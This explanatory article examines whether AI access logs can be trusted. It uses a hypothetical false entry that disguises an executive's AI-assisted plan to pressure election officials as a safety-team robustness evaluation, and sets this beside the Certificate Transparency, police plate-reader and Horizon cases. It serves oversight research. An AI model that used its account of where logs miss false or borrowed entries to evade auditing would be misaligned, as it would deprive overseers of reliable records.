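# Append-only integrity and truthful entries in AI access logs

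## What is an AI access log, and what would a false entry look like?

An AI access log records each use of a powerful AI model by people or programs with privileged access to it. Each entry lists who used the model, when, why, and what they did with it. Banks and hospitals keep similar records of which employee opened which account or patient file. Some researchers want such logs for the most capable AI models because a few people at the companies that build them can use versions the public never sees.

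Cryptographers know how to build a log whose past entries nobody can change, delete or reorder without leaving evidence. That protection starts only when an entry arrives, so an entry that was false on arrival stays in the log unchanged, and every later integrity check still passes. How likely a log is to contain false entries depends on who writes each part of an entry and who else could have seen the event.

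### Privileged access

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The public uses versions that developers have trained to refuse certain requests and surrounded with filters and monitoring. People inside the company can work with looser restrictions. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it, and uses "privileged access" to describe the position of insiders who can use that system. AI systems can also have such access, such as an agent (a model that acts through software tools) that runs experiments for the research staff.

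Some of these models have few safeguards or none. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, reports that employees of AI developers get access to "helpful-only" models, which follow instructions with few guardrails. The report was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. Developers have ordinary reasons to keep such models. For example, a researcher testing whether a model could help design a weapon learns little if the model refuses. Technical staff also frequently fine-tune models, meaning they train them further on new examples, and any round of fine-tuning can produce a model that ignores its developer's rules. Securing one dangerous model file is therefore not enough.

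The reason for logging all this is the fear of a coup. Forethought argues that one person or a small group could seize power, even in an established democracy, if they had exclusive access to AI that surpasses top human experts in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. People attempting a coup have always needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order or talk about it, but someone with a large AI workforce would need far fewer of them. This is a forecast, and Forethought wrote in April 2025 that every risk factor it describes depends on AI much more advanced than the models of that time.

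One of their remedies is for developers to log internal use and review it for patterns, taking into account each user's role and duties, because misuse may only become apparent over many sessions. If a developer does not share a powerful capability with trusted outsiders, such as auditors or legislators, it should at least give them the logs and transcripts of its use. But the people whose use most needs recording often have the most say over what the logs contain. The scheme's acknowledged weakest point is that a chief executive could demand unrestricted, unmonitored access by citing productivity or legal liability, and a head of state could do so by citing national security.

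### The fields of an entry

Outsiders know little about how developers record internal use. Stix and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report: "Very little is publicly known about internal deployments." Outsiders therefore have to reconstruct a typical log entry from proposals and draft standards.

According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the November 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging, a log entry can have a timestamp, a label for the component, system, user or outside observer that generated it, a code for the type of event, a payload with the core data, and a priority. Zhao's *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives similar, invented records for an agent that sends emails. They list the agent's name and version, the account it acted for, the tool it called, the recipient, a fingerprint of the attachment, and the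 time. A log of privileged access also needs to record the reason for the access and what happened during it.

| Field | What it holds | Who composes it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The person or program on whose authority the session ran | The login system supplies the account; the submitter may add or substitute a team or role |
| Declared purpose | The reason for the use | The user |
| Model version | Which model ran, and with which safeguards | The software that serves the model |
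| Time | Start and end of the session | The clock of the same software |
| Summary | A line or two on what the user did | The submitter, who may be the user, an assistant or another AI model |
| Transcript hash | A fingerprint of the session's full text | The software that stores the transcript |

The submitter is whoever writes the entry and sends it to the log. The transcript is the full text of the session, including the prompts, the model's outputs and any calls the model made to other software. A hash is a short string computed from that text. Any change to the text gives a different string, and in practice nobody can recover the text from the string. A log can therefore use the hash to refer to a long, confidential session without exposing it.

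Developers could divide the work differently. The ISO/IEC draft allows for entries that system components generate automatically, entries that users, operators or auditors write by hand, and entries that come from external systems such as monitoring tools. Software can detect which model ran and for how long, but not why somebody wanted to run it, so in every design the declared purpose is a claim made by the user, even when the user picks it from a menu.

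### A false entry

Suppose an executive at an AI developer uses an unrestricted model to plan how to pressure election officials, including which ones might give in, what would persuade them, and when to approach them. The false log entry reads "safety team; robustness evaluation; red-team prompts". A robustness evaluation tests whether a model keeps to its rules when someone tries to make it break them, and red-team prompts are the hostile inputs that testers write for these evaluations.

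The principal is false, since no one on the safety team took part, and so are the declared purpose and the summary. The other three fields are correct. The serving software recorded the right model and hours, and the hash matches the session in which the executive did the planning. These true fields make the entry more convincing, because a reviewer who checks whether anyone used that model that evening will find that someone did.

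The lie is also plausible, because real robustness evaluation would leave similar traces. Safety testers use unrestricted models and type alarming things into them. Forethought concedes that legitimate and illegitimate uses are hard to tell apart here: some coup-related misuse shades into legal activity such as lobbying, and an honest test of dangerous capabilities can look like an attempt to exploit them. For research that could serve either end, Forethought suggests that developers allow the activity by default, log it, and later compare it with the official duties of the person who carried it out. That comparison would not expose the executive, because the log falsely records both a safety team and robustness evaluation, which is work a safety team does.

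A false entry can also come from carelessness, as when an employee in a hurry copies yesterday's purpose and summary into today's form. A reader of the log cannot tell whether the author of a false entry was careless or deceptive.

### Integrity, truthfulness and completeness

A reader who trusts an access log relies on several distinct properties, which information security tends to group under the word "integrity". *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) uses the word for data and systems that remain authentic and uncorrupted throughout their life, and lists tamper-proof logging among the defences for AI infrastructure, alongside access controls and programmes against insider threats. The ISO/IEC draft goes further and describes "validation and integrity checking" as ensuring that log data is accurate, complete and free of tampering. Each of these three properties needs separate evidence.

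Append-only integrity means that nobody can change, remove or reorder recorded entries without detection. The executive's assistant would have breached it by logging the session honestly and then rewriting the entry a month later. Hash structures called Merkle trees would expose the change to anyone who had kept an earlier fingerprint of the log. Truthfulness means that an entry correctly describes its event, and this is the only property that the entry about robustness evaluation breaches. Completeness means that every event that belongs in the log is there, so an executive who ran the session with no entry at all would breach only completeness.

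Financial auditors have long used a similar division. ISA 315, an international auditing standard, distinguishes occurrence, meaning that recorded events happened, from completeness, meaning that every event was recorded. An invented sale in a company's books fails on occurrence, while an omitted debt fails on completeness. To test occurrence, an auditor starts from the books and looks for outside evidence of each item. To test completeness, the auditor starts from outside sources, such as confirmations from third parties, and traces them into the books. Zhao applies the same distinction to AI agents.

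However, an entry can pass a test for occurrence and still be untruthful, as the executive's entry does. A session did take place with that model at that time, so an auditor who tested only for occurrence would pass the entry.

Zhao's worked example shows that an intact log is not necessarily complete. A firm gives an auditor its email agent's log, in which every entry is signed and linked to the previous one by a hash. The log passes verification. It records three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway, which the agent does not control, shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, someone may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The signatures cannot show which of these happened, because they authenticate only the entries that are in the log.

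A log alone cannot show that every email an agent sent had permission. In one possible history of a month, the agent sends two emails, both with permission, and logs them. In another, it also sends a third without permission and leaves it out of the log. The log is the same in both histories, so any rule that reads only the log must give the same verdict in both. "Every email had permission" would be wrong in the second history, and "some email lacked permission" would be wrong in the first. The only verdict that is never wrong is that the log does not contain enough evidence to decide. Signing the log or lodging a fingerprint of it with an outsider does not help, because the missing email never had an entry.

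Zhao's model assumes that the party keeping the log may leave actions out but never records one it did not take, so the proof concerns completeness. The reasoning extends easily to false descriptions. In one history, the safety team runs a robustness evaluation, and in the other, the executive plans a campaign of pressure, but the submitter sends the same description in both. The two entries differ only in the transcript hash, which a reader cannot interpret without the transcript, so the log alone is not enough to tell the histories apart. An experiment that Zhao cites is consistent with this. A hash chain over the log that an agent's own software kept flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software flagged them all.

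### What current rules require

The most prominent legal duty to keep AI logs is *Article 12* of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be capable of logging events automatically for as long as they exist. High-risk systems include those for uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and certain systems tied to the regulated products in Annex I. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring once a system is in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, and these do not include a declared purpose. They are the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

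These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which lawmakers adopted in July 2026 partly because the technical standards were late, delays them until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Under the earlier timetable, all of the Act's rules would have applied by 2 August 2027. Most systems already in use on the new dates will have to comply only if their designs change significantly afterwards.

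It is doubtful that Article 12 covers the executive's session, but internal use alone does not rule it out. The Act counts a system as "put into service" when a provider supplies it for its own use in the Union, and a company's private system can meet that description. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union and found that "deploy" could in most cases mean more than public release. The high-risk requirement is harder to meet. Annex III sorts systems largely by intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The legal category therefore also depends on a declared purpose, and a general-purpose research model would not obviously become high-risk because one executive privately used it against election officials. The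 Act's exemption for research adds further uncertainty, as does the phrase "in the Union" for a developer whose staff work elsewhere. Even where Article 12 applies, it does not require anyone to publish a log.

Standards will fill in some of the detail. According to Zhao, ISO/IEC 24970 reached the final-draft stage on 28 August 2026. VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* reports that EN 18229-1, the European draft written to accompany the AI Act, refers to it. Most of this work concerns events inside the system. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* observes that current logs typically hold inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors, and argues that they miss failures of role and delegation between the people and the AI involved. The fields that the executive falsified are closer to those failures. The November 2025 text of ISO/IEC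 24970 does require truthfulness, in that logging functions must produce logs "accurately representing such events". But this requirement applies to the logging software, which can store exactly what a submitter typed without being able to check whether the safety team was present.

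## What does a Merkle proof show about an entry?

A Merkle proof shows that a given text is at a given place in a log and that the log has only grown since. The check uses the text's bytes, not its meaning, so the entry about a robustness evaluation passes just as an honest entry would.

### Building the tree

The formulas come from Certificate Transparency, the public log of website certificates. A certificate authority is a company or agency that browsers trust to confirm, by signing a certificate, which cryptographic key belongs to which website. Browsers accept certificates from hundreds of authorities, and a bad certificate can let its holder pose as somebody else's site. In 2011 an intruder obtained one for google.com from the Dutch authority DigiNotar. Dowling, Günther and colleagues note in *Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency* (2016) that attackers may have used it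 for weeks before anyone detected the interception of users in Iran. Engineers responded with public logs in which anyone can look for certificates that should not exist.

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define one formula for entries and another for everything above them:

```
leaf hash = HASH(0x00 || entry)
node hash = HASH(0x01 || left || right)
```

HASH stands for a function such as SHA-256, which turns an input of any length into 32 bytes, and the double bar joins strings end to end. The first byte marks whether an entry or a pair of hashes follows. Without it, an attacker could take two joined hashes from the middle of the tree and present them as an entry.

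Suppose a developer's access log holds eight entries, E1 to E8, and E6 is the false one ("safety team; robustness evaluation; red-team prompts"). The log software applies the first formula to each entry, which gives the leaf hashes a to h. It then applies the second formula to neighbouring pairs of hashes, and repeats this until one hash remains.

```
                 R
           /           \
          t             u
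        /   \         /   \
       p     q       r     s
      / \   / \     / \   / \
     a   b c   d   e   f g   h
     |   | |   |   |   | |   |
    E1  E2 E3 E4  E5  E6 E7 E8
```

The last hash, R, is the root. Changing one letter of E6 changes f, then r and u, and finally R. The log operator signs R together with the number of entries and the time, and gives readers the result, called a signed tree head or a checkpoint.

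### The inclusion proof for the false entry

An auditor has the signed root and a copy of E6, and wants to know whether E6 is really in the log. Downloading all eight entries would settle the matter, but an inclusion proof is shorter. For E6 it consists of the three hashes e, s and t, which are the ones the auditor lacks on the way up from f to the root. The auditor computes:

```
f = HASH(0x00 || E6)
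r = HASH(0x01 || e || f)
u = HASH(0x01 || r || s)
R = HASH(0x01 || t || u)
```

If the last line matches the signed root, E6 is in the log as its sixth entry. Proofs grow much more slowly than the log, so a proof for one entry among a million needs only about twenty hashes.

If the assistant had told the truth, E6 would have named the executive and described the plan to pressure election officials. The hashes f, r, u and R would have been different. But e, s and t depend only on the other seven entries, so the proof would have contained the same three hashes as the proof for the false entry. The auditor would have done the same four calculations, and the result would have matched the root that the operator signed in that case.

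### The consistency proof

Four more sessions follow and the log grows to twelve entries. The auditor receives a new signed root and wants to know whether the first eight entries are still as they were. Because eight is a power of two, the old tree survives whole as the left half of the new one. The consistency proof is therefore a single hash, v, from the top of a small tree over E9 to E12:

```
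new root = HASH(0x01 || R || v)
```

The auditor supplies R from an earlier visit. A match with R means the new log contains the old one unchanged. The hash v depends only on the text of the four new entries, so it too would have been the same if E6 had been true.

Most pairs of log sizes need more hashes. Suppose the auditor last checked the log when it held six entries, just after the false one arrived. When the log reached eight entries, the proof would have been r, s and t. Hashing t with r has to give the old root, and hashing t with the combined hash of r and s has to give the new one. Both calculations use the same r, which fixes the text of E6, so nobody can have replaced that entry in between.

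If the assistant admitted that it had lied in an entry and the operator replaced the lie with a true description, the next check against an old root would fail. The operator therefore has to add the correction as a new entry and leave the false one in place.

Dowling and colleagues proved that a dishonest operator of such a log cannot find two sets of entries with the same root, or produce a valid inclusion proof for an entry that is missing from the set. Nor can the operator link two roots with a valid consistency proof unless the older log is the beginning of the newer one. These results hold as long as nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. A fourth result, which also requires that nobody can forge the operator's signature, protects an honest operator from a reader who falsely accuses it of dropping an entry. The model attaches no meaning to the entries, and none of the four results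 concerns what they describe. Lavagnino (2026) is working on a more general framework in *What Makes a Log Transparent?*, which also treats the log as a record of how data "is added and distributed".

The auditor also needs the same root as everyone else. An operator could maintain two trees, show one to the board and the other to a regulator, and give each proofs that verify. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log can defeat their auditing this way. Readers can detect this by comparing roots, but the specification leaves open how they should do so. If a developer kept its access log and every past root in-house, it could rebuild the whole tree, and outsiders would have nothing to compare it with.

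### What a signature and a timestamp add

Hashes alone do not show who wrote an entry or when. In March 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, published a general standard for logs of signed statements as RFC 9943. The standard, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), requires the log service to verify the signature on every statement before registering it. It was written for software suppliers, who sign statements about components, test results and the like. After registration the supplier gets a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof. The sample receipt in the standard is for a log of eight entries and contains three hashes, as in the example above.

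A valid signature shows that whoever held a certain key signed exactly these words, and makes that hard for the signer to deny later. On E6 the signature would be the assistant's, so it would tie the assistant to the words "safety team" without committing the safety team to anything. RFC 9943 also allows one program to register statements for many signers, so the sender may not be the signer.

Even the link to the signer depends on the key staying secret. In *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, Helme (2026) recovered private keys belonging to the certificate authority eMudhra, including the numbers 4, 56 and 115. Anyone who worked them out could have signed in eMudhra's name.

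The log's timestamp records when an entry was registered. In Certificate Transparency, this is when the log accepted the certificate, and in RFC 9943, it is when the service added the statement. If the executive's session ran on Monday evening and the assistant filed the entry on Thursday, the timestamp will show Thursday. Monday appears only in the entry's own time field, which is part of its content like any other field. Birkholz and colleagues warn against assuming that the order of statements in a log matches the order in which their authors issued them.

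An entry's timestamp also does not prove that the event happened before that time. Certificate authorities can log a "precertificate", a signed declaration that they intend to issue a certificate. Occasionally they never issue the certificate, which leaves the log with a valid, dated entry about a certificate that does not exist.

The timestamp does establish that the text existed by a certain date, which can help an investigation. If the executive came under suspicion in June, nobody could write a harmless explanation then and pass it off as a record from March, as long as an outsider had kept a root from before June. This safeguard doesn't help in the running example, because the assistant wrote the harmless explanation in March.

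### How the designers describe the limit

Under RFC 9943, the log service treats a statement's content as opaque, and the signer may encrypt it. The signer can also register only the hash of a document that is too large or sensitive to hand over. An operator may adopt a policy that inspects content, but the required checks cover only the signature and certain header fields, and a policy may admit every authenticated submission. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that signers can make false statements on purpose or by accident, and that "registering a Statement only proves it was produced by an Issuer". Signers can also register some of their statements and hold back others.

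According to the standard, transparency holds dishonest signers accountable but does not prevent them from signing false statements. This works best when other people have the product itself. A supplier that signs a false test report also ships the software, which customers and security researchers can examine for years. An executive's private session with a model may leave nothing for outsiders to examine. The signed entry would still matter in an inquiry, because the assistant could not easily deny having made it, but something other than the log would have to prompt the inquiry.

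A log that refuses false entries can lose useful evidence. Trillian's *Transparent Logging*, a design guide for Google's open-source log software, recommends checking the format of submissions and who signed them, but keeping the format checks lax. In its words, a log "acts as an observatory, not as a police officer". Certificate logs may accept expired or badly formed certificates because rejecting them would hide evidence of an authority's mistakes. The same reasoning applies to an access log, since investigators would rather find the executive's false entry than learn that the software had rejected it and kept no copy.

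transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*, from a project that maintains tools for such logs, separates four checks that people tend to lump together as "verifying the log". A reader can check that an entry is in the log, that a new checkpoint extends the old ones, and that all users see the same entries. These three catch a misbehaving log operator, and standard software exists for them. The fourth check is on the entries themselves, and it needs someone who understands what they mean. "Lies can also be recorded in logs", as the article puts it.

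The fourth check also takes more work. Whoever does it has to download every entry, because an ordinary log cannot prove that a search has returned all the matches. In the running example, an auditor who searched for the executive's sessions would miss E6 even if the log returned every match, because E6 names the safety team.

Logs built for AI agents have the same limit. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades the integrity of an agent's records on four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. The scale is meant to rule out silent changes after the fact, so a log with a false entry could still get the top grade. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a working system with hash chains, Merkle trees and fingerprints on a blockchain. It explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal, and Zhao's proof depends on that gap.

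### The Claimant Model

Engineers at Google developed the Claimant Model to work out who should do the fourth check. Earlier projects had mostly adapted Certificate Transparency, sometimes without noticing that their version lacked something the original depended on.

Trillian's *Claimant Model* defines four roles. A claimant makes a claim, and a believer relies on it to do something that would be unreasonable if the claim were false. A verifier can find out whether the claim is true, and an arbiter can act if it is false. For certificates, the certificate authority is the claimant, and its claim is "I am authorised to certify this key for this domain". The browser is the believer. The domain's owner is the verifier, because only the owner knows whether the authority had permission. The browser's maker is the arbiter, because it can stop trusting the authority.

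Under the model, each claim must be falsifiable, meaning that somebody could in principle prove it false. A reader must be able to work out the claim from the signed text alone. If a claim has several parts, the verifiers must together be able to check every part.

In this scheme, the log is meant to ensure that the verifier sees every claim a believer has relied on. Trillian's *Claimant Model* states in its chapter on logs that the signature on a checkpoint has no bearing on whether the logged claims are true.

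Existing logs differ a good deal in who can act as verifier:

- The makers of the USB Armory, a small computer, log each firmware release with the version of the source code, the build tools and a hash of the finished program. Anyone can fetch that source, run those tools and see whether the result has the same hash.
- The Go programming language has a log with one fingerprint for each version of each software module. According to transparency.dev's *How to design a verifiable system*, anyone can do the checking, because a second entry for the same version exposes the fault.
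- Sigstore logs signatures on software under the signer's identity. Only the owner of the identity can tell whether a signature was really theirs.

A rebuilt program can match its logged hash and still contain malware, so a single entry may need several kinds of verifier. Google TrustFabric's *Clarify your verifiable system design*, a worksheet for people planning a log, uses the example of an invented phone maker that logs its software updates. Anyone can spot a repeated version number, but only the phone maker can say whether an update is its own, and it takes a security firm to find malicious code in a genuine update. According to the worksheet, being in the log gives no confidence in an entry if nobody actively verifies the entries or nothing happens when a bad one is found. The worksheet acknowledges that most domain owners do not watch Certificate Transparency logs.

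### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, was one of the owners who failed to watch. It runs certificate logs and offers customers a service that monitors such logs. It also operates a public resolver at 1.1.1.1, which looks up the numerical address behind a website's name. Anyone who could impersonate the resolver might read people's lookups or send users to the wrong place.

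From February 2024 to August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Fina submitted them to the public logs. Each entry contained a false claim that Fina had authority to certify a key for that address. The logs worked as intended, and a Merkle proof that any one of these entries was in the log would have verified.

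The first certificate dates from 18 February 2024. The earliest public notice in Cloudflare's timeline is a Hacker News forum post from 1 September 2025, more than 18 months later. Cloudflare then misfiled two private reports before its staff noticed a message on a public mailing list on 3 September. The same day, *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) listed three of the certificates that were still valid, along with the industry rule and the clause of Fina's own policy that they appeared to break.

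The logs caused very little of that delay. Laurie and colleagues calculate that a certificate with a log's timestamp can stay hidden from auditors for at most twice the log's merge delay, which is the time the operator has to add an accepted entry to the tree. Trillian's *Claimant Model In-Depth* gives the merge delay as 24 hours. So if the operators followed their logs' rules, anyone could have seen the first false entry within two days, but no one remarked on it for another year and a half.

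Only Cloudflare could say for certain that it had given no permission, and it lists three reasons why it missed the entries. Its monitoring did not raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Its alerts were filtered too little, and there were too many certificates for staff to review by hand. Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not switched them on for all its domains. Cloudflare also calls the discovery lucky, since most software that connects to resolvers does not require certificates to be logged, and Fina could have left these out of the logs.

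The consequences seem to have been mild. Fina revoked five of the twelve certificates within about half an hour of issuing them, although one from May 2025 stayed valid for more than three months. Microsoft trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Apple, Android and Mozilla did not, and Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had used the certificates to impersonate it. Within two days of Zhang's message, participants in the same discussion had also pointed to a suspicious Fina certificate for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle, and others for addresses on private networks.

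Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal testing and that someone had entered the wrong address. This fits the certificates, which name a fictional company, TEST D.D., and domains such as test1.hr. Fina also told Cloudflare that the private keys had never left its controlled environment and that it had destroyed them, but Cloudflare says it has no way to verify this. So Cloudflare could refute the claim of permission at once from its own knowledge, but had to take much of the rest on trust. The executive's assistant wrote something close to "internal testing" in E6.

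Detection can be much quicker. Dowling and colleagues describe a case from September 2015 in which, within three days of issue, Google employees found certificates for two Google subdomains that nobody at Google had requested. But a fault can go unnoticed even when anyone could check for it. iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reports that the certificates in the eMudhra case were public for about 18 months before anyone noticed the problem, although Helme needed only milliseconds to crack the keys.

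### Which fields of an access entry can anyone check?

In an AI access log, the submitter is the claimant. The believer is an auditor, board member or legislator who reads an entry and decides to take no action on the session. An access entry contains at least six claims, one for each field, and these claims have different verifiers.

| Field | When it is false | Who could show that | What they would need |
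|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Somebody else authorised the session | The person or team that the entry names | Sight of the entry, and freedom to object |
| Declared purpose | The user had another reason | Only the user knows for certain | Evidence of motive from outside the log |
| Model version | A different model ran, or the same one with other safeguards | Staff who run the model's servers | The servers' own records |
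| Time | The session ran at other hours | The same staff; any reader can spot a session that supposedly ended after the log's timestamp | The servers' own records |
| Summary | The description does not fit the session | Anyone who has read the transcript | The transcript |
| Transcript hash | The hash does not match the session's full text | Anyone with the transcript can recompute it; only whoever stored the transcript can say whether it is whole | The transcript |

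Anyone can repeat the USB Armory work and compare results, but nothing in the table can be checked that way. For an unreleased model, most of the verifiers work for the company whose conduct is in question. The transcript hash comes closest to a public check. It is a commitment, so anyone who later receives the transcript can confirm that it is the text that was hashed, but the hash is no use to an outside reader until then.

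The same is largely true of the summary. A reader cannot refute "red-team prompts" without the transcript, which discusses particular election officials and when to approach them.

No independent party can verify the declared purpose. It is also hard to falsify, because "robustness evaluation" has no fixed meaning outside the developer's own practice, and a reader cannot tell from the entry what would count against it. A more specific purpose would help somewhat. If the entry cited a numbered evaluation that the safety team had requested on a certain date, an auditor could check whether the request existed. But the executive could still cite a real request and use the session for something else.

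Another difficulty is that an AI developer may lack an independent arbiter. Browser makers can stop trusting a certificate authority, and they do not work for it. Inside an AI developer, the people who can withdraw someone's access may report to the executive who made the false entry.

The principal field has the nearest thing to a domain owner. Members of the safety team could recognise E6 as false if they read the log, much as Cloudflare recognised Fina's certificates. But each member can speak only for their own sessions, so someone would have to ask the whole team to establish that none of them was there. If the entry named a shared account or an automated agent, there might be nobody to ask. The executive has no reason to point out that their own name is missing from the entry.

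## Can a log show who was really using the model?

A log can show which account opened a session, because the login system checks that, but not who decided to run it. People lend each other passwords, do tasks for colleagues and leave work to software, so the account holder may have had nothing to do with the session.

Suppose the executive who wants to pressure election officials never touches the model. An assistant logs in with a password borrowed from a member of the safety team and sets an AI agent to work on the plan. There are now four candidates for the name in the entry:

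- The account belongs to the safety tester.
- The person at the keyboard is the assistant.
- The requester, meaning the person who asked for the work, is the executive.
- The program acting for them is the agent, which writes most of the prompts.

If a log entry has only one field for the principal, the software will fill it with the account, even though the principal here is the executive.

### Borrowed passwords in police search logs

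Police forces across the United States use Flock Safety cameras, which photograph passing cars and store their licence plate numbers in a database. Officers search the database through individual accounts, and the system logs each search with the account used and the reason the searcher typed in.

In late January 2025, a Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) agent used the password of a detective in Palos Heights, near Chicago, to search license plate reader data for someone suspected of an immigration violation. Illinois law forbids using plate readers for immigration enforcement. According to 404 Media's *Feds Used Local Cop's Password to Do Immigration Surveillance With Flock Cameras*, the detective did not know about the search. The news outlet Unraveled broke the story after a public-records request produced group chats about the search, and a 404 Media reader got more details through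 his own request. Ban the Cams' *DEA Agent Misuse of License Plate Reader Data* (2025), a summary of Unraveled's article, reports 24 searches and says the detective described sharing his login for drug investigations as common practice.

Much the same thing happened in Louisville, Kentucky, in February and March 2025. The fullest account is WKMS's *A DEA agent used Louisville's Flock camera database for immigration searches* (2025), by a reporter at the Kentucky Center for Investigative Reporting. The centre obtained the city's search log and found 150 searches with immigration-related reasons under one detective's account. The reason for 123 of them was "ERO", the abbreviation for the federal unit that arrests and deports immigrants. A city ordinance strictly limits how local police can help with such work.

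The centre's first report, which WKMS carried on 3 November, attributed the searches to the detective. The same day, WKMS later reported, the police chief widened an internal investigation to ask whether the detective had shared his login. In December, the department announced that he had given a DEA agent his password before 2025, for drug cases they were working on together, and that the agent had later used it for immigration searches without telling him. The detective's lawyer told WDRB that his client learned of the searches only afterwards.

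The searches stood out because the agent had typed the real reason. The DEA says the agent did not know the searches broke city policy and so had no reason to hide their purpose. If the agent had entered a drug-related reason, the same 150 searches would have looked like a drug detective's ordinary work, and the reporters would probably have overlooked them.

In the Indianapolis case, which is still only an allegation, prosecutors charged five officers with misusing license plate readers, according to court records released on 23 September 2026. One officer allegedly used a colleague's credentials to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times, according to *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* by the Institute for Justice, a law firm that represents residents suing two cities over the cameras. ABC News' *5 Indianapolis police officers charged with misusing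 license plate readers* (2026) reports that the police department itself spotted possible misuse and referred it to prosecutors. Neither source explains how investigators linked the searches under the colleague's account to the officer who was charged.

In all three cases the log showed the account holder's name. Group chats revealed the real user in Palos Heights, and internal inquiries did so in the other two cities. The cases are a skewed sample, since nobody can count the borrowed logins that never came to light. The Institute for Justice found that most of the stalking cases it reviewed surfaced because a victim complained to the police. A victim often has a suspect in mind, and investigators can then search every account's history for the victim's plate. The election officials in the executive's plan would not know that anyone had discussed them with a model, so they would not complain.

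### Horizon

A log can misattribute an entry even when nobody has shared a password. In the UK Post Office's Horizon system, support engineers could add transactions to a branch's accounts without borrowing a password, and those transactions could look like the work of the person who ran the branch.

In 2000 the Post Office introduced Horizon, a computer system operated by Fujitsu, to record sales and keep branch accounts. Subpostmasters ran many of the branches under contract. When Horizon showed shortfalls, the Post Office held the subpostmasters responsible and prosecuted some of them. A group of subpostmasters sued. *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) contains the High Court's findings on the system.

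Horizon had a fairly good protected log. *Database Security in Horizon Online* (Jenkins, 2017), an internal Fujitsu note, describes the version in use from 2010. Every message from a branch counter that could affect the accounts had a sequence number and a digital signature. After one o'clock each morning, the system copied the previous day's messages into files and sealed each file with a cryptographic value computed from its whole contents. Anyone who later retrieved the files could check the seals and signatures, and could use the sequence numbers to detect missing or duplicated messages.

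Fraser accepted the Post Office expert's description of this audit store as a "gold standard" that could contain only events originating at the counter, and he criticised the Post Office for failing to consult it in serious disputes. One subpostmaster, in Lepton, had paid the Post Office £76.09 because its management system recorded him as having reversed a customer's bill payment. He denied it and brought in a forensic accountant. A Fujitsu engineer eventually checked the audit data and found that the subpostmaster had not reversed the payment.

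But an event that originates at a counter may not come from the subpostmaster. Fraser found that Fujitsu could insert, edit or delete transaction data in branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent.

The original Horizon, which ran until 2010, is the closer parallel to an append-only log. According to Jenkins, nobody could change or delete a message in its message store, so the only way to corrupt the accounts was to add new messages. Support staff could add messages from the central servers, and occasionally needed to. Jenkins argued that such additions would be easy to spot, because counters were numbered 1 to 31 and servers 32 to 63. This was in dispute before the trial. By the time Fujitsu's witnesses gave evidence, they had accepted the account of a former support engineer, Richard Roll. Horizon's chief architect, Torstein Godeseth, who had contributed to Jenkins's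 note, confirmed that an inserted transaction would look as though the subpostmaster had made it.

For example, a fault had recorded a branch as selling 1,000 US dollars, worth £484, with no matching payment. In December 2007, with the Post Office's approval, Fujitsu engineers inserted an equal and opposite message to cancel it. They attached an explanatory comment that the branch could not see, and in their own record of the problem they advised against telling the branch. Afterwards the branch's accounts showed a loss of $1,000. An engineer attributed this to a genuine loss at the branch, a conclusion that Fraser called "simply insupportable".

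Records of what the engineers did were poor. Fraser found that the whole support team had for years held a role that let them do almost anything on the system, although the design reserved it for emergencies. No logs of privileged users existed before 2009, and until July 2015 the logs recorded only when those users logged on and off. An expert could still establish that staff had used the role 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019. Most of that use may have been harmless support work, but the logs could not show whether it was.

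The Post Office's *Rider*, a draft reply to the subpostmasters' claim, argued that no subpostmaster in its earlier complaints scheme had been able to identify a transaction that the Post Office had created, edited or deleted without consent. That is weak evidence if an inserted transaction looks like the subpostmaster's own. The truth eventually came from Roll's testimony and Fujitsu's internal fault reports, which surfaced in the litigation.

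An AI developer has engineers in a similar position. Someone who maintains the servers behind an unrestricted model may be able to start a session or write a log entry without going through the login page. Stronger logins would not prevent this, so the developer would also have to limit who can write to the systems behind the login page and record what those people do.

### Credentials that are hard to lend

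A password is information, so two people can know it. After its investigation, Louisville's police department began requiring two-factor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity to the password. How much this helps depends on the second factor. If it is a code sent to the detective's phone, he can read it out to the agent.

A hardware-bound credential ties the account to an object instead. Security keys that plug into a USB port work this way, and so can the chips in many laptops:

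1. When an employee enrols, the device generates a pair of keys. It gives the public key to the login system, which stores it with the employee's account, and keeps the private key inside the chip.
2. When somebody tries to log in to that account, the login system sends the device a random number.
3. The device waits for a touch and a PIN or fingerprint, then signs the number with the private key.
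4. The login system checks the signature against the stored public key.

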